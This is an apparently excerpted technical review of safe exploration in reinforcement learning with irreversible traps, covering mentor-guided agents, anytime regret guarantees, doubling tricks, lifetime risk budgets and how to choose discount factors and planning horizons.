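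The approach starts with an algorithm that predicts the mentor's choice and receives the right answer after every prediction. A modified version receives answers only when the agent asks, which it does on randomly chosen steps. With about 31,600 questions, this version makes about 32 wrong predictions over the whole run.

The agent must also ask in unfamiliar situations, here those more than 0.001 away from a relevant stored one. This takes about 1,000 further questions. Each wrong prediction the agent still acts on adds a risk of at most 0.001, so 32 of them add at most 3.2%. With a hundred million steps and the best settings for that length, the total extra risk falls to 1%. A longer run is safer because the agent asks about smaller differences.

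Finally, they show that any algorithm that avoids catastrophe in every setting of this kind also earns nearly as much reward as the mentor. Because "catastrophe" in the theorem can stand for any difference in where actions lead, an agent with a small extra risk also visits states with nearly the same probabilities as the mentor. Its regret is at most T + 1 times the bound on the extra risk, or about 32,000 out of a possible million. They measure this regret against a separate run of the mentor from the same starting point, so an agent in Hell gets no credit for acting well there.

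For n coordinates, regret and the number of questions both grow at most as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), again ignoring logarithms. Each bound therefore shrinks as a share of the run, but very slowly if n is large. For the share to fall to 10%, T has to be 10,000 with one coordinate, a trillion with five and 10^22 with ten. At a thousand steps per second, 10^22 steps would take more than twenty times the age of the universe. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that the bounds are barely sublinear for large n and that their algorithm isn't ready for practical use. They suggest giving the agent existing data at the start so that it doesn't have to cover the whole space with questions.

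In exchange, the agent needs only the distance to the nearest relevant stored situation, not a list of hypotheses or knowledge of L. But it approaches only its mentor's performance, while Kosoy's agent approaches the best possible performance even if its mentor is often inefficient.

As the horizon grows, the agent asks for help closer to what it knows. In Liaw and Plaut's setting, which has no mentor and no limit on the loss from a single action, a longer horizon instead lets the agent experiment further from what it knows.

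### Mentee

*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* proposes an agent called Mentee as an alternative to asymptotically optimal ones. Mentee handles even more general environments and never explores on its own initiative. When it isn't asking for help, it does whatever it expects to earn the most reward.

Mentee's rule for when to defer to the mentor resembles Inq's exploration rule, but the mentor chooses the exploratory actions, and Mentee also learns about the mentor's policy. Mentee is more likely to defer when it expects to learn more, and, as with exploration in Inq, the probability of deferring goes to zero.

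Cohen, Catt and Hutter prove that, with a bounded horizon, Mentee's value eventually at least matches the mentor's in every computable environment. Unlike Plaut and colleagues, they compare the two from whatever situation Mentee has reached, so the theorem still holds if Mentee is already in a trap. They concede that Mentee's exploration is safe but its exploitation may not be, since a wrong generalisation could lead it to destruction while it pursues reward.

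An approximate version of Mentee was tested in a 10 × 10 grid like the one in the Inq experiments, with added traps that gave a reward of −30 at every step forever. Each square had a 1 in 5 chance of holding a trap. The mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them, but otherwise moved at random. Over 20 runs, Mentee earned more on average than Thompson sampling, BayesExp, Inq and the mentor itself, while deferring to the mentor on 6.7% of steps. The other learners explored until they fell into traps. So even a mentor whose only skill is avoiding traps can be useful, though this one knew where every trap was.

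A newer design limits what an agent can do while pursuing reward. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026) describes an agent that consults several mentors less and less often and has sublinear regret compared with the best of them. Its safety theorem states that if a simple program can recognise an event, the agent's own reward-seeking policy never causes that event before a mentor has.

This covers part of the danger that Mentee does not cover. If no mentor has ever opened a valve, the agent won't open it first. But the theorem depends on precedent rather than harm, so it no longer applies once a mentor has opened the valve, even if doing so was safe only under the conditions at the time. It also doesn't cover disasters that can't be described simply.

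### Why exact planning is hard

An agent with good prior beliefs may still need a mentor. In principle, it could work out which plan has the highest expected value over everything it considers possible, as the agent did in the inspection problem. But when there are traps, this calculation is NP-hard, which means that a fast general method for it would also give fast methods for a large family of problems that have no known fast method.

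A puzzle shows why. An agent walks along a row of switches and sets each one up or down once. It has a list of rules and knows that one is in force, but not which one. Each rule names three settings, such as "switch 2 up, switch 5 down or switch 9 up", and the agent goes to Heaven as soon as it makes any setting named by the rule in force. If it reaches the end of the row without making one, it falls into Hell.

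Until the agent reaches Heaven, its only signal is that failure, so its plan amounts to choosing one setting for each switch. The best plan satisfies as many rules as possible. To find out whether any plan satisfies them all, the agent must solve 3-SAT, a standard NP-hard problem. With 50 switches there are about 10^15 combinations, even though the environment has only 52 states and is deterministic.

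The puzzle is hard because the trap leaves the agent only one attempt. If the end of the row led back to the start instead, the agent could set every switch up on one pass and every switch down on the next. Each rule includes at least one setting, up or down, so the agent would reach Heaven within two passes, and with a long horizon the lost time would hardly matter.

Kosoy's delegating agent avoids this calculation by planning for one hypothesis at a time, which is easy, and relying on the mentor to prevent fatal mistakes when the hypothesis is wrong. It must still update the probability of every hypothesis on its list, which is feasible only if the list is short enough.

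### Starting from what is safe

An agent can also receive outside knowledge before it starts. In informal notes, Kosoy proposes an "expanding safety envelope". Each hypothesis comes with a set of actions that are safe if the hypothesis is true, including a Blackwell-optimal action for every state. The agent starts by choosing at random among the actions that are safe under every remaining hypothesis. It eventually settles into some group of states and learns how these actions work there. This rules out some hypotheses, so more actions may now be safe under all those that remain, and the agent repeats the process with the larger set.

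In the inspection problem, inspecting is safe under every hypothesis, so the agent inspects. If the result is favorable, the leap is also safe under the only remaining hypothesis, and the agent can take it. In Heaven or Hell, no initial action is safe under every hypothesis, so the agent has no permissible first move.

Given an explicit list of hypotheses, a designer can check efficiently in advance whether the process will get stuck, whereas checking whether an arbitrary set of beliefs allows safe learning is NP-hard. Kosoy left open how quickly such an agent would learn. The idea also applies to quasi-traps. Existing regret bounds often depend on the worst mistake possible anywhere in the environment, and an agent that avoids serious mistakes might learn much faster than those bounds suggest.

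Liaw and Plaut's agent has no mentor either, but it does have prior knowledge. It can always abstain without penalty, and they assume that there is one input at which acting is beneficial. The agent expands outwards from this safe starting point. But many tasks have no safe way to abstain. For example, a surgeon can't safely stop halfway through an operation, and an aircraft can't stop in mid-air.

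### What the mentor has to know

All these guarantees depend on the mentor, and the one for Kosoy's agent requires that the mentor never take even a small risk of a trap. Suppose a shortcut has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing permanent ruin. A mentor who takes it once in 1,000 steps has a 0.1% chance of ruin over those steps. If the agent sees the mentor take the shortcut and survive, it rules out every hypothesis under which a sane mentor would avoid the shortcut. The agent may then take it at every step, which gives it a 63% chance of ruin over the next 1,000 steps.

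The guarantees of Plaut and colleagues still hold when the mentor takes risks, but they then allow the agent similar risks. A mentor with a 1 in 100,000 risk of catastrophe per step has only about a 0.005% chance of surviving a million steps, so an agent certain to cause a catastrophe would have almost no regret relative to that mentor. Plaut, Zhu and Russell reply that high-stakes applications should have a mentor who is almost always safe, and that it may be better not to build an application if no such mentor exists.

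Bad advice can also leave an agent worse off than no advice. *Bayesian Decision Making around Experts* (2025) tested agents that learn from an expert's results in slot machine problems. When the expert almost always chose at random among the wrong machines, its data didn't help. When the expert almost always behaved as if it were in a different world, the agents came to believe they were in that world and had higher regret than agents that started without any data. In both cases, the agents recovered once the expert was right often enough, and they could do so because a bad pull of a slot machine does no lasting damage.

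The mentor also has to be available. If a robot made ten decisions per second and deferred as often as Mentee did in the grid, it would ask about 40 questions a minute. A falling average rate of questions doesn't help much, because a new agent asks most of its questions early. Each question also needs an answer before the next step, and a human driver who is reading a book can't take over in a tenth of a second.

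The agent must also recognise when it needs help. Plaut and colleagues assume that the agent can measure distances between situations perfectly, but acknowledge that detecting unfamiliar situations reliably is still a major open problem. In *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution*, Plaut adds that researchers have studied such detection widely for image classification, but less for agents, which pose the greatest safety risks.

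A harder problem is that the agent asks for help mainly in unfamiliar situations, which may be unfamiliar to the mentor too. A pilot can advise on a storm because other pilots have flown through storms. Nobody has comparable experience with a new kind of machine or organism, so the mentor's answer may be a guess. This problem doesn't arise in Kosoy's model, where the mentor's actions are safe in every state.

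Cohen, Catt and Hutter offer a partial reply. Some long, dangerous sequences of actions are so complicated and strange that a mentor may never carry them out, even if the mentor wouldn't recognise the danger when someone else proposed them. An agent that explores only by letting the mentor act benefits from this, but one that proposes actions for approval does not. The three researchers prefer a veto where the mentor can reliably recognise danger, because it interferes less with the agent. However, the mentor's habits protect the agent only while the mentor is acting, and Mentee acts for itself more and more as it learns.

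Copying the mentor's habits also limits what an agent can achieve. Kosoy's agent takes only actions that, under its remaining hypotheses, the mentor might take. It can therefore combine human moves better than a human would, but it can't discover a move that no human would make. Mentee can discover such moves, but they aren't guaranteed to be safe.

Relying on a mentor also raises the question of how the mentor learned what is safe. Kosoy answers informally that individuals learn from other people, and that humanity as a whole started with inborn instincts and in a world where random actions rarely cause global, irreversible damage. Early humans could test unknown berries because a fatal mistake killed one person and the others learned from it. People can't learn this way when a single mistake could kill everyone, because nobody would be left to pass on the lesson.

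## Whether one policy can be safe at every horizon

The agents that learn safely from a mentor must be given their horizon in advance. Kosoy's agent sets its thresholds from the discount factor γ, and the agent of Plaut and colleagues sets them from the number of steps T. But people often don't know how long a system will run. An anytime guarantee would be more useful in those cases, because one fixed policy satisfies it at every horizon without taking the horizon as an input. Such guarantees are common for slot machines but much harder to get in environments with traps.

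### One policy or a family of policies

The difference came up in the comments on Kosoy's post *Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, about an agent whose mentor always has a small chance of taking a bad action. A reader objected that this agent must have a positive probability of entering a trap, and therefore linear regret.

Kosoy replied that this is true of a fixed policy. If the policy has probability p of entering a trap, its regret over t steps is at least of order p × t. But Kosoy's theorem is about a family of policies, one for each horizon t. Each has its own trap probability p(t), and if p(t) falls towards zero as t grows, p(t) × t grows more slowly than t.

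If p(t) = t^(−1/4) and a trapped agent loses 1 per step from the start, the expected loss is t^(3/4).

| Steps t | p(t) | Expected loss of the policy made for t | Expected loss of the policy made for 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁴ | 10% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 10⁸ | 1% | 1 million | 10 million |
| 10¹² | 0.1% | 1 billion | 100 billion |

Every policy in the family has linear regret if it runs for long enough. The family's regret is sublinear only because it uses a more careful policy for a longer horizon.

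The exponent comes from Kosoy's later delegating agent. This agent could fall into a trap if it discards the true hypothesis. The probability of discarding it is at most proportional to the threshold η, which shrinks as (1 − γ)^(1/4). Kosoy states that this is why the algorithm is not anytime.

In the earlier post, the mentor also has to become more careful as the horizon grows, which human mentors don't automatically do. The agent delegates on the order of t^(2/3) times in t steps, or roughly 10,000 times in a million steps and a million times in a billion. A mentor with a 1 in a million chance of a fatal mistake per decision would have a 1% chance of making one in 10,000 delegations, but a 63% chance in a million.

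Plaut and colleagues call choosing parameters as a function of the horizon T "the key to subconstant regret", meaning that the total extra risk approaches zero as T grows. With one coordinate, their agent asks for help at a distance of 0.001 if it expects a million steps and 0.0001 if it expects a hundred million, so the agent with the longer horizon is stricter from its first step.

Knowing the horizon can matter even when the agent knows its environment perfectly. Suppose an agent gets no reward while it waits, and can stop waiting only once. If it stops after s steps, it gets a reward of 1 per step for the next s steps and nothing afterwards. With a horizon of t, it should stop waiting halfway through and collect t/2. A fixed policy that stops waiting at step 1,000 collects at most 1,000 however long it runs, so its regret eventually grows linearly with t.

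### The doubling trick

Without traps, a simple method turns an algorithm that needs to know its horizon into one that doesn't. *What Doubling Tricks Can and Can't Do for Multi-Armed Bandits* (Besson and Kaufmann, 2018) traces it to work by Auer and colleagues in 1995. The agent runs the algorithm with a guessed horizon. When that horizon runs out, the agent discards everything it has learned and restarts the algorithm with a horizon twice as long.

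Suppose the original algorithm has a regret of at most c√T. With phases of L, 2L, 4L and so on, up to 2^k × L, the regrets add up to at most

c√L × (1 + √2 + 2 + … + 2^(k/2)),

which is less than c√(2^k × L) × √2/(√2 − 1). By the time the last phase begins, the agent has already run for almost 2^k × L steps. Its regret is therefore at most about 3.41 times what the algorithm would guarantee if it had known the horizon. Besson and Kaufmann show that multiplying the horizon by about 2.62 instead of 2 reduces this factor to 3.33, the lowest possible with this method.

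The phases have to get longer, because regret is typically linear if they are all the same length. For algorithms whose regret grows as log T, even doubling is too slow and raises their regret to the order of (log T)². Besson and Kaufmann recommend horizons that grow much faster for these algorithms.

### Why it fails with traps

The trick works for slot machines because each phase starts with the same opportunities as the one before, even though the agent forgets what it learned. But if the agent is in a trap, restarting the algorithm doesn't get it out.

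Suppose the first phase lasts 8,192 steps, each later phase is twice as long as the one before, and each phase's trap probability is its length to the power −1/4. The last column gives the risk for an agent that knew the total number of steps from the start.

| Phases completed | Total steps | Risk in the latest phase | Chance of being in a trap | Chance if the agent knew the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
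| 1 | 8,192 | 10.5% | 10.5% | 10.5% |
| 4 | 122,880 | 6.3% | 29.2% | 5.3% |
| 8 | about 2.1 million | 3.1% | 40.2% | 2.6% |
| 16 | about 537 million | 0.8% | 47.2% | 0.7% |
| No limit | no limit | approaches 0 | 49.4% | approaches 0 |

Each phase is safer than the one before, but the agent still has about a 49% chance of ending up in a trap. In the long run, it therefore loses about half its reward on average.

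A better schedule could lower the total risk, but not below the 10.5% that the agent risked in its first 8,192 steps. If each phase were 16 times as long as the previous one, its risk would be half as large, and the total would be about twice the risk of the first phase. An agent that kept its knowledge between phases might avoid most of the risk after the first phase.

Plaut and colleagues remark that standard doubling tricks can remove the need to know T, both for predicting the mentor's choices and for avoiding catastrophe. They are right about prediction, where a wrong guess does no lasting harm, but doubling can't preserve their guarantee against catastrophe. If the mentor always takes the least risky action, the agent's total extra risk can never fall as a run continues, so under a policy that doesn't know T, it can't approach zero unless it was zero all along. With one coordinate,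 their bound on the extra risk in a phase also shrinks roughly as T^(−1/4), so repeated phases add up much as they do in the table.

### The lifetime risk budget

The same problem affects every fixed policy, whether or not it restarts. Suppose the best policy receives 1 per step and never enters a trap, while an agent in a trap receives 0. Let δ be the probability that a fixed policy ever enters one. If δ is above zero, there is some step s by which the policy has taken at least half of that risk. From then on it loses at least δ/2 per step on average, so its regret after t steps is at least

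(δ/2) × (t − s).

As t grows, the average loss per step approaches δ. With δ = 1% and s = 1,000, regret is at least about 5,000 after a million steps and 5 million after a billion. A fixed policy can therefore have sublinear regret at every horizon only if its lifetime risk is exactly zero. (If even the best policy can't avoid some traps, the argument applies to the risk that a policy adds.)

In *The Survival Bandit Problem*, Riou, Honda and Sugiyama (2022) study a player who starts with a budget and must stop permanently when it runs out. One example is a medical trial that stops if the treatments do too much harm. They estimate the player's expected reward as roughly the chance of survival times what the player would earn if ruin were impossible. Even a small constant increase in the risk of ruin therefore reduces the expected reward by an amount proportional to T.

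For example, suppose the player has a budget of 5. A good machine wins 1 with probability 60% and loses 1 otherwise, and a bad machine has the odds reversed. A player who always uses the good machine has a 13.2% chance of eventual ruin. Trying the bad machine once at the start raises this to 15.4%. With an unlimited budget, that single try would lower the player's average winnings by 0.4. With a budget of 5 and a million rounds, it lowers them by about 4,400.

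Riou and colleagues prove that in this problem even a family of policies that know T can't have sublinear regret for every set of machines, because the player has to risk its budget to find out which machine is good. Their final policy uses a doubling trick, and they prove the weaker result that no other policy does better on some sets of machines without doing worse on others. A player who survives the early rounds has also usually built up a reserve to draw on in later experiments, an advantage that an agent facing a true trap lacks.

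### Taking no risk at all

An agent that takes only actions it knows to be safe has a lifetime risk of zero and doesn't need to know its horizon. Plaut and colleagues describe earlier research in which the agent knows exactly which actions cause catastrophe, or knows one completely safe policy and is reset periodically. An agent could follow a completely safe policy forever, but it might earn very little reward.

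Sometimes an agent can learn without taking any risk. Suppose a mentor brakes whenever an obstacle is closer than a certain distance, and the agent knows this rule but not the distance. Once it has seen the mentor brake at 48 metres and drive on at 53, it needs to ask the mentor only about distances between those two. It never has to guess, so the same policy is as safe as the mentor at every horizon. If obstacles appear at random distances between 0 and 100 metres and the mentor's threshold is 50, the agent asks roughly 27 questions in a million steps. A run ten times as long adds about five more.

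This depends on the mentor always following the rule. It also depends on the distances, because if they keep falling inside the remaining gap, the agent may have to ask at every step. Plaut and colleagues proved that for more complicated rules, an agent that asks on a vanishing share of steps can be almost certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case.

Riou and colleagues give an example in which the agent can avoid ruin without knowing which action is safe. Suppose at least one of K machines never loses money, and no machine can lose more than 1 per round. The agent always uses the machine with the best average so far. It abandons any machine whose total becomes negative, because the safe machine's average is at least zero. Each of the other K − 1 machines can therefore cost the agent at most 1 overall, so it can't be ruined if its starting budget is above K − 1.

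But avoiding ruin doesn't guarantee a good income. Suppose the safe machine always pays 0 and another wins 1 with probability 90% and loses 1 otherwise. Even if the player breaks ties between the averages in favor of the better machine, it has a 1 in 9 chance of abandoning that machine after an unlucky start. It then earns nothing forever, so its regret is linear although its risk of ruin is zero. A safe machine with a steady income would solve this by paying for further tries. Riou and colleagues note that Kumar and Kleinberg (2022) achieved logarithmic regret in a related problem by assuming an action that always replenishes the budget, but that most of the applications Riou and colleagues consider have no such action.

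### Accepting a very small risk

A designer could instead set a lifetime risk budget δ and keep the policy within it, for example by allowing half of it in the first phase, a quarter in the next and so on. Regret is still linear, but trap risk accounts for at most δ of it per step. With δ = 0.1%, the agent loses on average at most one step's reward in a thousand to traps, however long it runs, which would be good enough for many purposes.

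This puts the agent at a disadvantage early on. In the table with p(t), a policy made for 10,000 steps could accept a 10% risk, but one with a lifetime risk limit of 0.1% has to be a hundred times as careful from the start. In Kosoy's algorithm, lowering η from 0.1 to 0.001 allows up to 100 times as many delegations and multiplies the bound on the reward lost through delegation by 10,000. With η at 0.001, intervals kept at 10 steps and all other factors set to 1, the bound guarantees nothing for horizons below about 10 million steps.

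Halving the distance at which Plaut and colleagues' agent asks for help halves the bound on its extra risk. It also raises the bound on the number of questions the agent asks about unfamiliar situations, by a factor that depends on how many coordinates describe a situation. That bound doubles with one coordinate, grows 32-fold with five, and grows 1,024-fold with ten.

A real machine can't have a lifetime risk of exactly zero. *Value Learning is only Asymptotically Safe* gives the example of cosmic rays, which could in principle flip just the right bits in a computer's memory to convince a well-designed agent that people would be better off dead. The post calls this tiny but positive probability a risk worth taking. The risk doesn't count as regret if the best policy would run on the same hardware, but it means that "safe at every horizon" can at best mean safe enough over any period that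 matters.

### Forgiving past mistakes

Anytime guarantees become possible again if the standard ignores the lasting effects of past mistakes, as asymptotic optimality does. Suppose we measure the agent's loss in each phase of the doubling example against the best it could do from where that phase began. Being in a trap then adds no loss after the phase in which the agent entered it. A phase of length L has an expected loss of at most L^(3/4), and the doubling trick increases the total by a factor of only about 2.5. By this standard the agent has sublinear regret at every horizon, even though it has a 49% chance of ending up in Hell.

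This standard is reasonable if mistakes are quasi-traps. If the worst mistake sets the agent back 1,000 steps, and it is expected to make at most 0.5 such mistakes over its whole life, it loses at most 500 steps on average. This loss is fixed, so it becomes negligible over a long enough run.

### Extending a system's life

Operators may run a system longer than they first planned. Suppose a machine makes one decision per second and its designers expect it to run for a year, or about 31.5 million steps. With p(t) = t^(−1/4), they accept a 1.3% chance of a trap. If they had planned for ten years, they would have accepted only 0.75% over the whole period.

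After a year, the operators extend the machine's life by nine years and adjust its settings accordingly. The new phase adds about a 0.77% risk of entering a trap, for a total of 2.1%. The operators could avoid the added risk by restricting the machine to actions known to be safe, but they can't undo the 1.3% risk from the first year. In a fleet of 1,000 such machines, about 13 would already have entered a trap.

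Operators could sensibly extend only the machines that still work. If a trap shows immediately and affects nothing else, the surviving machines are no worse off. But the lost machines would also have worked for nine more years, and the original settings didn't account for that loss. A trap may also still be hidden after one year, or it may damage something that other people go on using.

In the survival problem, extending the horizon can put even a healthy system at risk. Riou and colleagues point out that a player that can lose at most 1 per round is safe from ruin once its budget exceeds the number of rounds left. With a budget of 300 and 200 rounds left, it can experiment freely, because it will finish with at least 100 even if it loses every round. If the operators then add 1,000 rounds, a player with 100 left can be ruined. Had it known about the extra rounds, it would have protected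 its budget.

The timing of the decision therefore matters. An agent with a fixed end date is least careful just before that date, so an extension announced on the last day comes after most of the careless choices. Planning for too long a life can instead waste the mentor's time. In Kosoy's scaling, a horizon ten times as long requires about 78% more requests for help, and some of those requests are unnecessary if the operators retire the system early.

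## On what grounds a horizon could be chosen

Where there are traps, designers usually have to choose an agent's horizon before it starts. For a system that may run for decades, they need a reason to choose one horizon over another, and that reason depends on what the discount factor γ stands for.

According to Dewanto and Gallagher, γ sometimes describes something real, such as people's preference for early rewards or the chance that the agent will stop working. Otherwise it is artificial, and designers use it to keep infinite sums finite or to make learning easier. Unlike a γ that describes something real, an artificial one has no correct value, so designers can judge it only by how well it works.

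The earlier trap, which gives a reward of 5 once and nothing afterwards, is a simple test of any rule for choosing a horizon. An agent with a safe reward of 1 per step refuses the trap only when H = 1/(1 − γ) is above 5.

### What the principals prefer

One view is that γ should reflect how much the agent's principals, the people it works for, value later outcomes compared with earlier ones. In *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning*, Pitis (2019) asks what conditions on preferences would justify this choice.

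Pitis starts from seven axioms. Four are the standard conditions for maximising expected utility. Under the other three, the agent is indifferent between policies that lead to exactly the same behaviour, ranks plans the same way before and after it acts, and hardly cares about changes to its plans in the very distant future. Together they imply that the utility of taking action a in state s is

U = R(s, a) + Γ(s, a) × (expected utility of what follows).

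Γ works like a discount factor, but it can vary by state and action. It can exceed 1 for some of them, provided that the weight on distant outcomes eventually shrinks toward zero. The axioms allow a constant γ but don't require one.

Pitis gives an example with an irreversible choice. An agent walks forever along a cliff with three parallel paths and can jump down a level but never climb back. The low path has a utility of 100, the middle one 0 and the high one 50, and Pitis also assigns utilities to four routes that combine them. These preferences don't seem irrational, but no constant γ reproduces them in a model with one state per path. At γ = 0.9, a model fitted to the best routes ranks staying on the middle path above staying on the high one.

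Pitis also proves that for any γ, some reward function makes the agent's best policy the same as the one its principals would choose. Suppose the principals value permanent safety at 100 and the trap at 5. A designer who wants γ = 0.5 can set the reward for each safe step to 100 − 0.5 × 100 = 50. Staying safe is then worth 50/(1 − 0.5) = 100, so an agent with a horizon of two steps avoids the trap. The choice of γ therefore has no meaning apart from the rewards. But the designer must already know the long-run value of each action to set these rewards. The proof also guarantees a match only for the best policy. The chosen rewards and γ can still rank two inferior policies in the wrong order, which matters for an agent that is still learning.

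*Discounted Reinforcement Learning Is Not an Optimization Problem* (Naik, Shariff and colleagues, 2019) argues against using γ to define the goal at all when a task never ends. The usual definition calls a policy optimal if it has the highest discounted value in every state. Large systems can't represent every possible policy, and among those they can represent, there may be none that is best in every state. If one policy is worth 10 in state X and 2 in state Y, and another is worth 6 in both, neither is better in both states.

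The designer then has to decide how much each state counts. Naik and colleagues argue against giving the initial state special weight, since a long-lived agent may never return to it. They prefer to weight each state by the share of time the agent spends there. With those weights, the average discounted value, multiplied by 1 − γ, equals the average reward per step for every γ. The discount factor therefore doesn't affect which policy is best, and they recommend maximising average reward directly.

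The argument relies on the assumption that the share of time spent in each state doesn't depend on where the agent starts. A trap breaks this assumption because an agent following the same policy can spend all its time in safety from one starting state and all its time in the trap from another. The designer therefore has to give the starting state special treatment after all.

Even where preferences are a sensible basis for γ, they are hard to turn into a number. Pitis cites a 2002 review that found little empirical support for constant discounting as a description of how people choose. The number also depends on the length of a step. For a machine that decides every second, a person's discount rate of 3% a year translates to a γ about one billionth below 1. Small errors in γ matter too, since raising it from 0.990 to 0.991 makes a permanent income worth 11% more.

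A discount rate that seems modest can also make permanent harm look minor. At 3% a year, a loss that begins in a century has 5% of the weight of one that begins today. The principals may accept that weighting for themselves, but no one has asked the people who would suffer the loss.

### How long the agent will survive

A constant γ is equivalent to a fixed chance of stopping at each step, so designers could set γ to the agent's real chance of continuing. They could then discount later rewards without claiming that those rewards are less valuable.

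Designers rarely know this chance exactly. Suppose the hazard, the chance of stopping at each step, is either 0.1 or 0.001, and both are equally likely. The weight of a reward t steps away is then the average of the two survival chances:

½ × 0.9^t + ½ × 0.999^t.

| Steps ahead | Weight | Probability that the hazard is 0.1, if the agent survives that long | Chance of stopping at the next step |
|---|---|---|---|
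| 0 | 1 | 50% | 0.0505 |
| 10 | 0.67 | 26% | 0.0268 |
| 50 | 0.48 | 0.5% | 0.0015 |
| 100 | 0.45 | 0.003% | 0.0010 |

An agent that has survived 100 steps almost certainly faces the lower hazard, so distant rewards lose weight at the lower rate. The horizon therefore lengthens with delay, even though each possible hazard is constant. If the agent updates its hazard estimate as it survives, it keeps to its original plans, because the weights are tied to particular dates, as in the growing schedules described earlier.

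The biologist Peter Sozou worked out a continuous version in 1998, which *A Computational Analysis of Aberrant Delay Discounting in Psychiatric Disorders* summarises. If the probability of a hazard λ is proportional to e^(−λ/k), averaging over all hazards gives a weight of exactly 1/(1 + kt) at delay t, which psychologists call hyperbolic discounting. Adamou, Berman and colleagues (2020) point out in *Microfoundations of Discounting* that an exact hyperbola needs this particular kind of uncertainty, so it isn't a general rule.

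Economists have applied the same reasoning to interest rates. Weitzman (1998), in *Why the Far-Distant Future Should Be Discounted at Its Lowest Possible Rate*, showed that when the future rate is uncertain, the lowest possible rate applies to the very distant future. Freeman, Groom and Pizer report that the UK and France have adopted discount rates that decline with time to evaluate public projects. Discounting at an interest rate is usually justified on the grounds that people can invest money they receive early. This justification holds for losses that money can make good, and a permanent loss may not be one of them.

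Averaging weights rather than hazards makes a large difference to an agent near a trap. The averaged weights in the example add up to (10 + 1,000)/2 = 505, so the agent turns down any single reward below 505 that would bring permanent ruin. Averaging the two hazards first would instead give a hazard of 0.0505 per step and a horizon of about 20.

But the result depends heavily on the lowest hazard considered possible. Giving a 1% probability to a hazard of one in a million per step adds about 10,000 steps to the total. With Sozou's distribution, the sum of the weights is infinite because hazards arbitrarily close to zero are possible. The agent would then refuse to accept permanent ruin in exchange for any finite reward.

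The rule is also circular, because an agent's caution affects how long it survives. Dewanto and Gallagher warn that a constant γ can misstate survival when stopping depends on the agent's actions. Suppose outside accidents stop the agent with probability 0.001 per step, and a risky action raises the reward for that step from 1 to 2 but has a 1% chance of permanent ruin. If designers estimate γ from the records of careful agents, they get H = 1,000. An agent with that horizon refuses the risky action, so its survival matches the estimate. If they estimate γ from reckless agents, they get H of about 91. An agent with that horizon takes the risky action at every step, so its survival also matches the estimate, but its expected total reward is about 182 instead of 1,000.

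The second agent counts the trap twice, once as a possible outcome of its action and once as a reason to care less about the future. To avoid this, engineers would have to separate accidents the agent can't influence from those it causes. For a new kind of system, they may have few records of either.

Even if the hazard is correct, a horizon based on the agent's survival can give too little weight to harm that outlasts the agent. Suppose a robot that maintains a town's reservoir has a 20% chance of breaking down each year. It would give damage that begins in 20 years about 1% of the weight of damage today, although the town will still need the water. The designer can instead count outcomes for as long as the town needs the reservoir. That requires a judgement about whose losses matter, so the agent's survival alone can't determine the horizon.

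### How slowly the environment recovers

Designers could also base the horizon on the agent's surroundings, making it long enough for the agent to treat quasi-traps as temporary setbacks. If recovery takes 1,000 steps without reward, H has to be above about 9,500, nearly ten times the recovery time, for the agent to lose less than 10% of its remaining value.

For average reward, theorists have a more exact measure, the span of the optimal bias, which is the largest difference in total reward that a better starting state can make under a Blackwell-optimal policy. *Span-Based Optimal Sample Complexity for Weakly Communicating and General Average Reward MDPs* (Zurek and Chen, 2024) describes a method that sets the horizon to the span divided by ε, the acceptable loss per step. With a span of 50 and an acceptable loss of 0.01, the horizon is 5,000 steps.

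This formula requires a weakly communicating environment, in which every state can be reached from every other, apart from some that the agent soon leaves for good. Such an environment has no traps. For environments without this property, Zurek and Chen add another quantity, the longest expected time that any policy spends in states it will eventually leave forever. An action with a one in a million risk of a permanent trap makes this time a million steps. They prove that the data needed to find a good policy grows with this time. Traps that take a long time to fall into therefore make an environment harder to learn, even for an agent that can practise safely in a simulator.

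All these quantities and the Blackwell threshold are unknown at the start. Researchers have shown that no method can reliably estimate the span to within a constant factor from a reasonable amount of data. Zamir, Zurek and Chen (2026), in *Optimal Variance-Dependent Regret Bounds for Infinite-Horizon MDPs*, show how much not knowing the span can increase an agent's regret. Part of that regret doesn't grow with the length of the run, apart from logarithmic factors. This part can be proportional to the span if the agent knows the span, but otherwise it must grow at least as the square of the span in the worst case. With a span of 100, not knowing it can make this part about 100 times larger, other factors being equal.

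People who operate and repair the equipment could often estimate the longest recovery time, but they can only list failures from which something has recovered. A true trap has no recovery time, so no finite horizon meets the rule. If the designer leaves traps off the list, an agent with a horizon of 9,500 steps can still accept permanent ruin for a single reward of 9,501.

### How much data the agent has

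Earlier results on estimation error suggested lengthening the horizon as data accumulates. Zurek and Chen (2025), in *Span-Agnostic Optimal Sample Complexity and Oracle Inequalities for Average-Reward RL*, give a way to do this without knowing the span, which they call horizon calibration. The learner starts with n samples of every action in every state and proceeds as follows:

1. Build a model from the observed frequencies.
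2. List the horizons that are powers of two between √n and n. For a million samples, these are the ten values from 1,024 to 524,288.
3. For each horizon, find the best policy in the model and calculate a lower bound on its true long-run reward per step.
4. Keep the policy with the highest lower bound.

The best horizon balances two losses. Leaving out constants and logarithms, short sight costs about span/H per step, and fitting noise in the data costs about H/n. With a span of 100 and a million samples, they compare as follows:

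| H | Loss from short sight | Loss from fitting noise |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 0.001 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 100,000 | 0.001 | 0.1 |

The two are equal when H is the square root of n × span, so four times as much data justifies twice the horizon. Calibration achieves nearly the same result by comparing lower bounds the learner can calculate from its data. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the policy's shortfall is then at most proportional to √((span + 1)/n), which matches the best possible rate.

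The lower bound is also meant to certify how well the policy will perform, but its constants are large. For 10 states, 2 actions and 95% confidence, it guarantees nothing until the learner has at least 18 million samples of each action in each state.

Zurek and Chen assume a weakly communicating environment and a simulator that can sample any action in any state. In *Mixing Regularization for Average-Reward Q-Learning and Q-Planning*, Roger, Qian and colleagues (2026) instead start from an existing policy that can reach every state from any other, so the agent has no traps to avoid.

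Calibration goes wrong in an environment with a trap. The lower bound uses the value of the worst state, since in a weakly communicating environment the best long-run average is the same from every state. If one state is a permanent trap with no reward, the worst value is 0 at every horizon, and only the deduction for uncertainty differs. That deduction is smallest at the shortest horizon, so the method chooses that one. With a million samples, it would choose 1,024 steps, however much the trap mattered in the long run.

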